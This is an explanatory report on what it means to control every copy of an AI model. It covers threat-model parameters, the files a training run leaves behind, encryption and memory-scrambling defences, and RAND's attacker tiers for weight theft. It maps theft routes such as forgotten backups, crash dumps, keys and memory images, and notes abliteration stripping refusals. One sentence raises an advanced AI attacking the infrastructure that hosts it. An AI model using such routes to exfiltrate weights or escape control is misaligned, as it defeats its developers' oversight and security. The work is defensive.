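# What it would mean to control every copy of an AI model: assets, holders and adversaries

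## What a claim to control all copies asserts

A trained AI model is a collection of computer files, made up mostly of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Many developers of leading models keep these files private and let customers use the model over the internet. When such a developer, or a government, claims to control every copy, it means that nobody else can run the model without its permission. Companies have a commercial interest in this being true. The public may also have an interest in it, since some models could help people break into computer systems or build weapons.

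The meaning of a claim to control every copy of a model depends on which forms of the model, which machines and which related materials the claim covers, and the speaker may or may not have stated these. The same model exists in unfinished, compressed, encrypted and modified forms, often on machines that belong to several organisations. An outsider may also be able to build an equivalent from material that nobody would call a copy.

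### Why the weights are enough

Today's models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that programmers do not write the model's abilities by hand. Pre-training, the first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which post-training then refines for particular uses. The same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

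Running the finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, began its study of how to secure weights with this asymmetry. Reproducing the weights takes the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into them, but someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture (the arrangement of the network, which engineers choose before training starts) and computing power for inference (running a trained model). RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND does not expect secrecy about the architecture to delay a thief for long, because an engineer could memorise the architecture, many employees need to know it, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

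Many of a developer's restrictions on use are separate from the weights. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Such a system may include a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can also watch for misuse. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer cannot ban someone who runs the weights on private hardware, because that person does not need an account.

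Other restraints are part of the weights, because post-training can teach a model to refuse certain requests. A copy includes these restraints, but its holder can remove them. The evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it applies equally to stolen weights. CBS News describes a technique called abliteration that removes the safety constraints from such a model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone can tamper with open models arbitrarily and trivially disable external filters. It lists tamper resistance as a research goal and careful selection of training data as one way to pursue it. Until that research succeeds, a claim of control cannot rely on the model's own refusals.

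Copying also leaves the original in place. After a successful exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system, the developer's own files still work, so the developer may notice nothing. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, which are long-running intrusions by well-resourced groups such as state agencies, go undiscovered for years. Getting the files back would not help either, since the thief could have made more copies. By RAND's count, one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case by 2024, and arguably two; the press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A claim to control all copies therefore asserts that no copy exists outside the developer's control, though the developer can search only its own machines.

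### Five parameters

Engineers write a threat model to say what a system is safe against. The *Threat Modeling Guide* that W3C, the web's standards body, wrote for its working groups asks them to document the system under analysis, the threats, the assumptions, the responsibilities left to other actors, the responses chosen and any remaining risk. "We control every copy" gives the conclusion of such a document without the rest. AI security has no agreed form for supplying the rest. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, calls for harmonised terminology as one of the field's foundations.

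A claim to control all copies has a definite meaning once it specifies five parameters: a protected set, a list of permitted holders, an adversary, a limit on effort, and an equivalence threshold. For example, using invented figures, a developer might claim that a criminal group of ten people with one million dollars and six months cannot obtain a model that scores within five points of the developer's own on a named set of tests, provided that the listed artifacts stay with the listed holders.

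The protected set is the list of artifacts that the claim covers. The final weights are an obvious entry. Others are checkpoints, which are states of the model saved during or after training, and optimizer state, the extra numbers a developer saves so that training can resume. The set can also include quantized copies and adapters. A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits, so it is smaller and usually a little less accurate. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that turns a base model into a fine-tuned one, meaning one trained further for a particular purpose. If the person making the claim does not list the artifacts, a forgotten backup cannot refute the claim, because nobody can say whether the claim covered it.

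What the list should include depends on its purpose. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) proposes a way for the owner of an image-generating model to prove to a court that another model derives from it. Under its threat model, a stolen model still counts as the owner's after fine-tuning, small changes to the weights, quantization or pruning (the removal of some of the weights). A model independently retrained from scratch does not count, and distillation, the training of a new model on the outputs of an old one, is a boundary case. This definition is sensible for ownership disputes but too narrow for security, because a model retrained from scratch can do the same harm as a stolen one.

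A holder is any person, organisation or system that has a copy or can make one. This includes an administrator who has never copied anything but whose account can read the files. RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them, so a developer can reduce the number of holders by giving staff interfaces that let them work with a model without being able to copy it. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. If the claim does not name the permitted holders, whoever makes it can say that any copy later found was authorised.

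The adversary is the person or group that the controls have to withstand, and defining it includes stating the position from which they start. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who has already broken into the server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights there, but who is not a physical insider and so must send the data out over the network. The paper excludes distillation and treats part of a model as far less valuable than the whole. These assumptions make it possible to calculate how well an attack or a defence would do, but the results don't cover an employee who copies the weights to a USB drive. The adversary could also be an AI system. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for firms that sell security services for AI, list threat modelling for cases in which an advanced AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it.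 A claim that names no adversary either covers everybody, which no one could establish, or covers only people who never tried to obtain a copy.

Effort is the money, people and time the adversary may spend on the attempt. It needs its own entry because a powerful state can assign a small team or a large one to an operation. RAND instead combines funding, expertise and access into a single scale of five attacker tiers, which it calls operational capacity, and accepts the loss of detail. The cost of an attack depends partly on what the adversary already has. Finding or buying the software flaw needed for a break-in might cost 500,000 dollars, but RAND points out that a state that already maintains a stock of such tools, and can reuse them, pays much less for one more attack. RAND's feasibility estimates are for a single operation, and it notes that the chance of at least one success rises when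 many attempts are likely. For example, if each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If effort is unlimited, the claim is false for any set of controls, because someone with unlimited money and time can get through all of them or train an equivalent model.

The equivalence threshold states how well a substitute must perform before it counts as the protected model. Without one, a developer could dismiss any leak by saying that the leaked version differs from the real model. A threshold near perfection would exclude a slightly damaged copy, while a very low one would include every chatbot. The choice of test matters as much as the score. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot concedes its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but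 says it outperforms two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If Moonshot is right, Kimi K3 is above the threshold on one task and below it on others. The adversary can also improve a substitute before using it, so the relevant score is the one the substitute reaches after that work. The *Singapore Consensus* applies the same reasoning to open-weight models when it asks evaluators to consider the harm possible after malicious fine-tuning.

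### Asset closure

The parameters above make it possible to state the claim exactly. This report introduces the formulation and uses "asset closure" as a working term, without claiming that the term is established.

A collection of artifacts is sufficient if the named adversary can use it, together with public resources, to produce a model above the equivalence threshold within the effort allowed. Public resources include open-weight models, published methods, public data and rented computing power. The claim of control requires that the uncontrolled artifacts contain no sufficient collection, a condition called asset closure, and that the controls on the protected set withstand the adversary.

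A little notation shows how the two conditions fit together. Let C be the protected set, U everything relevant that lies outside it, and B the adversary's budget. Write m(X) for the least it would cost the adversary to turn a collection X, plus public resources, into a model above the threshold. Write k(T) for the least it would cost to get some part T of the protected set past its controls. The claim holds if, for every such part T,

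k(T) + m(U ∪ T) > B.

If the adversary steals nothing, T is empty, k(T) is zero and the condition becomes m(U) > B, which is closure. All the other cases concern protection.

Under the inequality, one budget has to pay for both the theft and the work that remains afterwards. If an attacker with 100,000 dollars must spend 60,000 to steal a checkpoint and another 50,000 to finish training it, the claim still holds, although the attacker could afford either step alone. The inequality also makes closure easier to test. Additional material never raises the adversary's costs, because the adversary can leave it unused, so the developer can test U as a whole instead of checking each subset. This test cautiously assumes that the adversary can get everything uncontrolled for free. Money stands here for money, people and time. A full statement would limit each separately, and the adversary would have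 to stay within all three limits.

The weak point is that developers can't measure m(U) directly. They have to estimate it, and for some routes they will estimate it badly. RAND's experts agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about how feasible AI-specific attacks are. These attacks include distillation and extraction (reconstructing a model by querying it).

Closure means that the developer's list of artifacts is complete, and protection means that the artifacts on it are guarded well enough. A developer can meet one condition and fail the other. It may guard the final weights well but forget a backup on an ordinary file server, or it may list every artifact correctly and guard them all badly. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among its 38 ways to steal weights, in the category of attacks that bypass the main security system. The two conditions also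 call for different evidence. When hired testers fail to break into the system that holds the weights, the developer learns something about that system's security but nothing about artifacts stored elsewhere. An inventory doesn't show how well the artifacts are guarded, and it helps with closure only if someone has also worked out what an outsider could make from the items left off it.

Timing also affects closure, because a training run can produce checkpoints long before the model is finished. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its stock market listing filing that it had delayed pre-training of a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened safeguards against theft of weights and intellectual property. If Anthropic had started the run first, the early checkpoints would have been easier to steal until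 the stronger safeguards were in place.

### Harmless files that combine

Sufficiency depends on the whole collection of files someone can obtain. An adapter does nothing by itself, but if the base model is public, anyone who obtains the adapter can combine the two into the complete fine-tuned model. The adapter, though small, therefore needs the same protection as the whole model. If the base model is secret, an outsider needs both files, and a developer can block this route by guarding either one well.

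Encryption works in the same way. An encrypted checkpoint, or ciphertext, and its key are each useless without the other. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that developers encrypt checkpoints and backups with hardware-protected keys, log and restrict the restoring of backups, and change keys when a model moves from training to serving customers. A developer that follows this advice can replace the ciphertext in the protected set with the key, but must also include every place where the decrypted weights appear, such as the memory of the machines that run the model. RAND counts the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes, as an advantage for the defence. A key is tiny and lacks that advantage, which is a good reason to keep it inside a chip that never releases it.

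Hiding only part of a model does not reliably protect it. Some companies ship models to customers' devices and shield some of the weights, either by keeping them in a secure area of the processor or by scrambling them. *MirageNet* (2026) describes how these schemes fail, though it may overstate their faults because it proposes a defence of its own. The private weights often resemble those of a public model closely enough for an attacker to identify and recover the scrambled ones. By also querying the protected model, the attacker can produce a near-identical clone. The exposed weights and the public model were each harmless alone, but the designers had in effect left a collection of assets outside their controls that was sufficient to reproduce the model.

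For closure, then, a developer has to control at least one member of every sufficient collection. It can often choose the member that is easiest to guard, but other people's actions can make that choice inadequate. For example, if a company builds adapters on a partner's secret base model and relies on that secrecy, the adapters become sufficient once the partner publishes the base model.

### How the protected set grows

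The protected set also depends on how much the adversary can spend. Suppose an outsider with a checkpoint from early in a training run would have to pay $2 million to finish the training and bring the model above the threshold, and that this cost halves every year. These numbers are invented.

| Adversary's budget | When the adversary finishes the training | Cost of finishing | Place of the checkpoint |
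|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 dollars | this year | 2,000,000 dollars | outside the protected set |
| 1 billion dollars | this year | 2,000,000 dollars | inside |
| 100,000 dollars | in five years | 62,500 dollars | inside |

The developer can leave the checkpoint on an ordinary server this year and still truthfully claim control against the adversary with $100,000. To make that claim truthfully against the adversary with $1 billion, it has to move the checkpoint under controls that would stop that adversary.

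An adversary with a billion dollars might not need the checkpoint at all if a leading system costs hundreds of millions to develop from scratch. Developing one also takes data, algorithmic knowledge and time, so the claim's time limit matters. Suppose development from scratch would take eighteen months and finishing the checkpoint one month. If the claim covers attempts of up to three months, the adversary can succeed only with the checkpoint, so guarding it is worthwhile. If the claim covers attempts of up to two years, the adversary can succeed without stealing anything, and no list of guarded artifacts will make the claim true.

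The last row of the table shows why a protected set needs a date. A list that was complete when the developer drew it up becomes incomplete as training gets cheaper. A thief can copy the checkpoint in year one, while the developer still considers it worthless, and wait until it is cheaper to finish, so moving it into the vault in year five would be too late. A developer whose claim is meant to last five years therefore has to estimate what it would cost to finish the checkpoint in year five, and protect or delete it from the start on that basis.

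### When an equivalent is public

RAND excludes models that are already public from its scope, reasoning that securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. The same reasoning applies to a secret model that has a public equivalent. In the notation above, m(U) falls below B because the adversary can download what it needs. Even flawless controls on the secret model's files no longer keep the capability from anyone, though the developer may still have commercial reasons to guard those files.

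How soon this happens depends on the threshold. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that the most advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months. If that holds, a claim to control every copy of an ordinary frontier model would stay useful for less than a year. But this is a general tendency. A claim about one dangerous ability, such as help with weapons, could stay useful for longer if open models lag further behind in that ability, or for less time if they lead in it.

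The developer that makes the claim has little say over how long it holds, because someone else will usually make the release that ends it. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News quotes their argument that defenders against AI-equipped attackers need "models with comparable capabilities".

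## What a training run leaves behind

When no public model can replace a secret one, a developer's claim to control every copy depends on how complete its list of protected files is. To make that list, the developer has to know what its training run produced. Companies with closed models publish little about this, so the best evidence comes from open projects. These include BLOOM, a model that the research collaboration BigScience trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, and Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Closed developers probably have the same kinds of files, since they face the same hardware failures and memory limits, but they may keep more or fewer copies, and for different periods.

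### Storage arithmetic

Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, which for this purpose are the same as weights. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At 4 bits it takes up about 0.5 TB, plus a little for the scaling factors that quantized formats need.

A checkpoint from which training can resume is about seven times as large as the 16-bit weights. Training software does most of its calculations with 16-bit weights but, as Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains, it also keeps a 32-bit master copy. It applies every update to that copy, then rounds the result to 16 bits for the next step. The optimizer, the part of the software that calculates the updates, usually uses Adam, a method that keeps two running averages for every parameter.

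| Content of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | For one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two Adam averages, 32 bits each | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

BLOOM's published sizes can be used to check the estimate of 14 bytes per parameter. BigScience (2022) lists 176,247,271,424 parameters, 329 GB for the 16-bit weights and 2.3 TB for the full checkpoint. Both sizes look too small, because two bytes per parameter would come to 352 GB and fourteen to 2.47 TB. They are probably in binary units, in which a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes and 352 GB becomes 328. The checkpoint's online repository, BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states*, has a listed size of 2.51 TB. In decimal units that is 14.2 bytes per parameter, within 2 per cent of the estimate.

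dgaff (2022), in *How much disk does each of the bloom models require?*, asked the project about storage, and a BigScience member suggested a rule of thumb of 13 times the number of parameters for training. Dividing 2.3 trillion by 176 billion gives 13, so the rule may come from the same mixture of units. For a model with a trillion parameters it would be a terabyte too low.

A checkpoint can also omit the 16-bit weights, which software can recreate by rounding the master copy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts only the master copy and the two averages, which gives 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 12 bytes per parameter. Checkpoint size can vary between stages of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.7 TB for a full checkpoint in pre-training and 14.5 TB for one in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards.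 The 14-byte figure is therefore an estimate to check against the actual files.

### Hundreds of saved states

Large training runs save their state in frequent checkpoints because hardware fails often. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of an Nvidia H100 chip at about one in 50,000 hours, or one failure every three hours in a cluster of 16,384. The much smaller cluster that BigScience used to train BLOOM lost one or two chips a week. According to Hugging Face, the team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every three hours. Keeping all 950 checkpoints from the 95,000 steps would have taken 2.4 petabytes, and the team sometimes ran out of disk space. BigScience published 19 checkpoints, one for every 5,000 steps. To claim control of every copy, a developer in the same position would have to know whether anyone had deleted the other 931 and whether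 any of them had been backed up first.

Newer runs also save many checkpoints. The Beam developers saved one every 250 steps in pre-training and every two steps in their reinforcement learning run. Ai2 saves at least every 1,000 steps, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), and has published 267 checkpoints of a single one-billion-parameter model. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists Olmo 3 checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 for the first stage alone. At one save per 1,000 steps, that stage would produce more than 1,400 checkpoints.

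An unfinished checkpoint can be run, but it may perform badly. *How2Everything* (2026) tested how well models write instructions for everyday procedures. Ai2's older 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model scored 0.09 after 9,000 steps and 10.43 at the end of pre-training. It reached 22.29 after midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data, and 27.36 after post-training. Whoever holds the last pre-training checkpoint can continue training it, so it may need protection even if it scores below a developer's equivalence threshold of, say, 20 on this test.

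The training of Olmo 3 gives an idea of what that would cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the roughly 56 days it took to train and evaluate the version with 32 billion parameters. The main part of pre-training took 44.5 days. The other 11.5 went to midtraining, then an extension to longer texts, then post-training. The paper puts the total cost at 2.75 million dollars, counting 1,024 chips at two dollars an hour each. At that rate, the last 11.5 days cost about 565,000 dollars, so someone who obtained the checkpoint from the end of pre-training would pay about a fifth of the full price for computing. They would also need suitable data and a recipe, both of which Ai2 publishes and a closed developer would normally keep secret.

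The finished model need not be the last checkpoint. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints produced a model consistently stronger than any of the six. Anyone with all six could repeat the calculation with very little compute, and any one of the six would probably pass a performance threshold set slightly below the released model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 merged models with the checkpoint already chosen as the base model, which came from step 1,056,000 of a run that continued to step 1,067,920. A rule that protects "the final weights" doesn't make clear which of these files it covers.

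Training also leaves failed and discarded versions, each of which is a complete model. Ettinger and colleagues describe two parallel midtraining runs, whose results they merged, and several attempts with different settings at each stage of post-training. A checkpoint can also be the starting point for another model. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) traces a model with 120 billion parameters back through versions with 9, 5 and 2 billion. While the main run of the 5-billion version continued, a parallel machine ran experiments on an earlier checkpoint from that run. Someone searching only the main run's storage folder would not find that copy.

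### Copies that software and people make

Saving a checkpoint creates further copies on the way to disk. To let training continue, many systems first copy the state from the accelerators (the specialised chips) into the host computer's ordinary memory, then write it to disk. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) reserves a block of host memory for this and reuses it for every checkpoint, so the latest state may stay there until the next one overwrites it. Copying may also continue after a run stops. In Beam's system, the saving service runs separately from the training job and can finish writing a staged checkpoint after the job crashes.

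Each accelerator usually holds and saves only part of the state, called a shard. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* distinguishes sharded checkpoints from consolidated ones, which common serving programs can load directly. One shard cannot run by itself, but a full set contains the model, usually with the information needed to assemble it. The system in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) labels each piece with its role and its position in the whole, so that training can resume on a different arrangement of machines.

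Accelerator memory also holds the weights, often in several copies. BigScience reports that one copy of BLOOM occupied 48 of the 384 chips used to train it, so the cluster held eight copies during training. Once a model is in service, its developer loads a copy onto each of many sets of machines, called serving replicas. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that these copies stay in memory for long periods, often in data centres the developer doesn't own.

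Software that loads a model may leave another copy on disk. BigScience's page for BLOOM, for example, gives a command that starts a server and connects it to a folder of downloaded files on the user's disk, so the weights can remain after the server stops. Researchers also make copies by hand. For *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of what models represent internally, the researchers loaded 37 early checkpoints of one Olmo model and 20 of another. At a company that keeps its weights private, similar work would put complete models on research machines.

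Storage systems also make snapshots (records of a disk at a given moment) and backups. Deleting a checkpoint from the working disk does not remove it from earlier snapshots or backups. When a program or machine fails, the operating system may save the contents of memory, which can include weights, to a file called a crash dump.

The table brings these artifacts together. The lifetimes are typical ones, since each developer sets its own rules.

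| Artifact | Who or what creates it | How long it lasts | Does it run as it is? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoint | Training software, on a schedule | Hours to years | Yes, sometimes after conversion, but less capably | The rest of the training |
| Final checkpoint | Training software | As long as the developer uses the model, often longer | Yes, sometimes after conversion | Nothing |
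| Optimizer state with master copy | Training software | As long as training might resume | After conversion | Nothing |
| Adam averages alone | Someone who separates them from the checkpoint | Until someone deletes them | No | All the weights |
| Averaged or merged weights | Researchers comparing candidates | Until someone deletes them, including rejected ones | Yes | Nothing |
| One shard | The process on each accelerator | As long as its checkpoint | No | The other shards |
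| Checkpoint staged in host memory | Saving software | Until something overwrites it | After conversion | Sometimes shards from other machines |
| Quantized copy | Engineers preparing the model for service | As long as the service, often longer | Yes | Nothing, apart from some accuracy |
| Adapter | Whoever fine-tunes the model | As long as the customer or product needs it | No | The base model |
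| Evaluation or interpretability copy | Researchers | Often longer than the project | Yes | Nothing |
| Serving replica | Deployment software | While the service runs | Yes | Nothing |
| Disk cache of weights | Loading software, automatically | Until someone clears it | Yes | Nothing |
| Snapshot or backup | Storage software | A set period, possibly longer than the original | After restoration | The key, if there is one |
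| Crash dump | Operating system | Until someone deletes it | No | The position of the weights, and any missing parts |
| Image of accelerator memory | Whoever captures it | As long as its holder keeps it | No | The layout, and parts on other chips |
| Encrypted checkpoint | Storage or publishing software | As long as any copy of the file | No | The key |
| Encryption key | Key-management service | Until the service and all backups delete it | No | The encrypted file |
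| Key-value cache | Serving software | Usually minutes or hours | No | All the weights |

### Optimizer state and key-value caches

The name "optimizer state" suggests something separate from the model, and people who work with it can mistakenly assume that it is. In *Update README.md*, ybelkada proposed a change to BLOOM's documentation, saying that the "optimizer-states" repository held only optimizer states. Another participant asked whether it already contained the full weights, which it did. One of the people involved admitted that they had not dared to download 2.3 TB to check.

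The size alone could have answered the question. Adam's two averages for BLOOM would take 1.41 TB, or 2.11 TB with the master copy. A 2.51 TB repository is large enough to also hold the 16-bit weights. *Reversible Foundations* used file sizes in this way to check the identity of its first three public models, and its calculated parameter counts matched the published ones to within 0.004 per cent. A developer that knows the number format can do the same for files with uninformative names.

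If an optimizer file includes the master copy, it contains the model at higher precision than the version in service. The Adam averages by themselves do not. With small corrections left out, Adam updates a weight w as follows, where g is the gradient (the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's error), β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade, and η sets the size of the step:

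m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/√v

The averages m and v record how each weight has been changing but not its value. The gradient depends on the weights, so the averages contain some information about them, but a thief with only m and v would still have to find a trillion starting values. Developers seldom have a reason to store the averages separately from the weights, so in practice they should protect the whole file.

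The word "cache" causes the opposite confusion. As a language model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys (unrelated to encryption keys) and values, for each token in each layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This key-value cache holds intermediate results from one conversation and does not contain the weights. Someone who steals it cannot run the model with it but may learn what a user wrote, so it still needs protection for privacy. A disk cache of downloaded weights is a complete copy of them, and when the Olmo-core software loads a checkpoint for training, it builds caches of weights in an 8-bit format. A security rule that exempts "caches" would exempt all three, including the two that hold weights.

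### Encrypted files

An encrypted checkpoint counts as a copy for any adversary who can get the key within the effort allowed. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts each tensor (an array of weights) with its own randomly generated key, then encrypts those keys with a master key and stores them in the file's header. Anyone can read the tensors' names and shapes in the header, but a digital signature reveals any tampering. To open the file, the loading program verifies the signature, checks the conditions for use and gets the master key from a local file or from a remote key service that does its own checks.

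Zhu and colleagues assume an adversary who has the complete file and every available tool for analysing it, but no keys. They also assume that the key service is trustworthy, and do not address how to protect it or distribute keys. To measure how encryption affects speed, they saved and loaded six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Loading the largest into a common serving program took 112 seconds instead of 8, but the program then produced text at nearly the same speed. They tested no attacks. This matters little for the encryption itself, which uses a standard algorithm, but the results provide no evidence about the security of the key service or key distribution.

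Once the program has decrypted a tensor, it keeps the readable version in memory to avoid decrypting it again. The format therefore protects the file in storage and in transit, but an authorised user's machine ends up with ordinary weights. The format also allows partial encryption. In a test on a model with 399 tensors, encrypting a random tenth of them added only about 5 per cent to the time needed to save the file. Zhu and colleagues suggest that encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts can provide strong confidentiality, but they did not test what an attacker could do with the rest. A similar public model may help an attacker to fill the gaps, as *MirageNet* found with other schemes that hide part of a model. A developer should count a partly encrypted file as a copy until it has tested whether an attacker could do this.

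With full encryption, the developer must protect the key instead of the file, and Zhu and colleagues say that developers can distribute the encrypted file even through public model sites. The protected set must include the master key, which is only 32 bytes long, any backups of the key service, and the accounts that can make the service release the key. Changing the key doesn't protect encrypted files that someone has already copied, since the old key still opens them. A thief can keep such a file for years in case the key leaks. Because the encrypted files can't be read without their key, destroying every copy of the key can erase a model.

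### Scrambled memory

Encrypting stored files does not protect the weights while a model runs. Some accelerators offer confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps the cloud provider's software out of a customer's work. According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia's version encrypts data on its way to the accelerator but leaves the weights unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, behind access controls. Their software, CloakLM, tries to make a stolen copy of that memory hard to use. It loads layers into memory in a shuffled order, scatters the 2 MB memory pages that hold the weights, and fills spare capacity on the connection between host and accelerator with dummy traffic.

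The paper's threat model assumes an adversary in the same data centre who can read accelerator memory or watch the connection from outside the serving system. It treats the host computer, its operating system and its drivers as trusted, so it excludes an attacker who takes over the host. The paper does not cover training. It aims to make an attack cost at least as much as training an equivalent model from scratch.

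Jain and colleagues copied accelerator memory by a published method, then tried the pieces in different orders, looking for one that made the model give a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With it, they failed in the same time to rebuild even a 64 MB model. A model of that size fills 32 pages of memory, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, so blind guessing was bound to fail. In another experiment, they simulated an attacker who taps the connection, without using real tapping hardware. Without shuffling, the attacker's copy of a small two-way classifier had an accuracy of about 0.9. Shuffling reduced this to about 0.5, no better than chance.

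These results show that CloakLM defeats attacks that rely on an orderly memory layout. They fall well short of the paper's standard, since eight hours of guessing takes far less effort than training a large model, and a better attacker might work out the order piece by piece. Jain and colleagues expect determined adversaries to find ways around the defence. A scrambled memory image still contains every weight in readable form and lacks only their order, whereas a well-encrypted file gives an attacker without the key nothing comparable to work with. A developer whose named adversary has months and expert staff should therefore treat a full memory image as a copy of the model, even if it is scrambled.

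The record of where each page went then needs the same protection as a key. For 2 TB of weights in 2 MB pages, a map with eight bytes per page would take less than 8 MB. CloakLM relies on the host to keep this information secret, so a crash dump from the host could reveal it.

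## RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights

A developer can use an inventory to identify which files to guard, but not which attackers its controls should withstand. People who work on AI security needed a common scale for that, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, provided one. It sorts attackers into five tiers of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The terms are still in use; RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, for example, proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models.

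### Method and scope

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to the report's methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Of the 32, fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts. Six came from national security agencies and six from the information security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND also reviewed academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press coverage, mainly to check and illustrate what the experts told it.

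RAND used this material to compile 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to advance a theft of weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. A vector qualified if RAND found a real attack that had used it against some digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases that were not public.

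The report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of a frontier model's weights. It leaves out sabotage, the misuse of legitimate access, and the security of training data and source code. Its scope is still wider than it looks, because "mimicry" includes extraction and distillation, which don't involve taking a file.

RAND's report excludes public models and any others whose weights nobody considers critical to secure. One reason to consider weights critical is that the model could endanger the public, but RAND says that methods for assessing such dangers are at an early stage. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the report's lead author, Nevo said he worried most about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible. If a model could do that, he would not care that its developer had a better one a few months later. The report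 sets no equivalence threshold, but Nevo's reasoning suggests one tied to a dangerous ability rather than to the current frontier.

RAND considers five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research on large trained models, internal use, a public API (an interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model), and on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model. For each security level, it gives a single list of measures covering all five environments, so a developer has to work out how a rule written for its own servers applies to a customer's servers.

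### Five tiers of attacker and five levels of defence

RAND defines each tier by the resources that go into a single operation.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
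| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100, in various professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

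The tier names are only examples, and an attacker's resources take precedence over them. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it makes a low-priority attempt. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher, who have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already have access. RAND grouped insiders with syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A developer that has defended against outside criminals but not against its own staff has not reached SL3.

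The budgets rise unevenly. The limit jumps from $10 million for OC4 to $1 billion for OC5, so a $50 million operation exceeds OC4, and a developer's claim to meet SL4 does not cover it.

RAND also describes its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the lower ones. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard state operations, but an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

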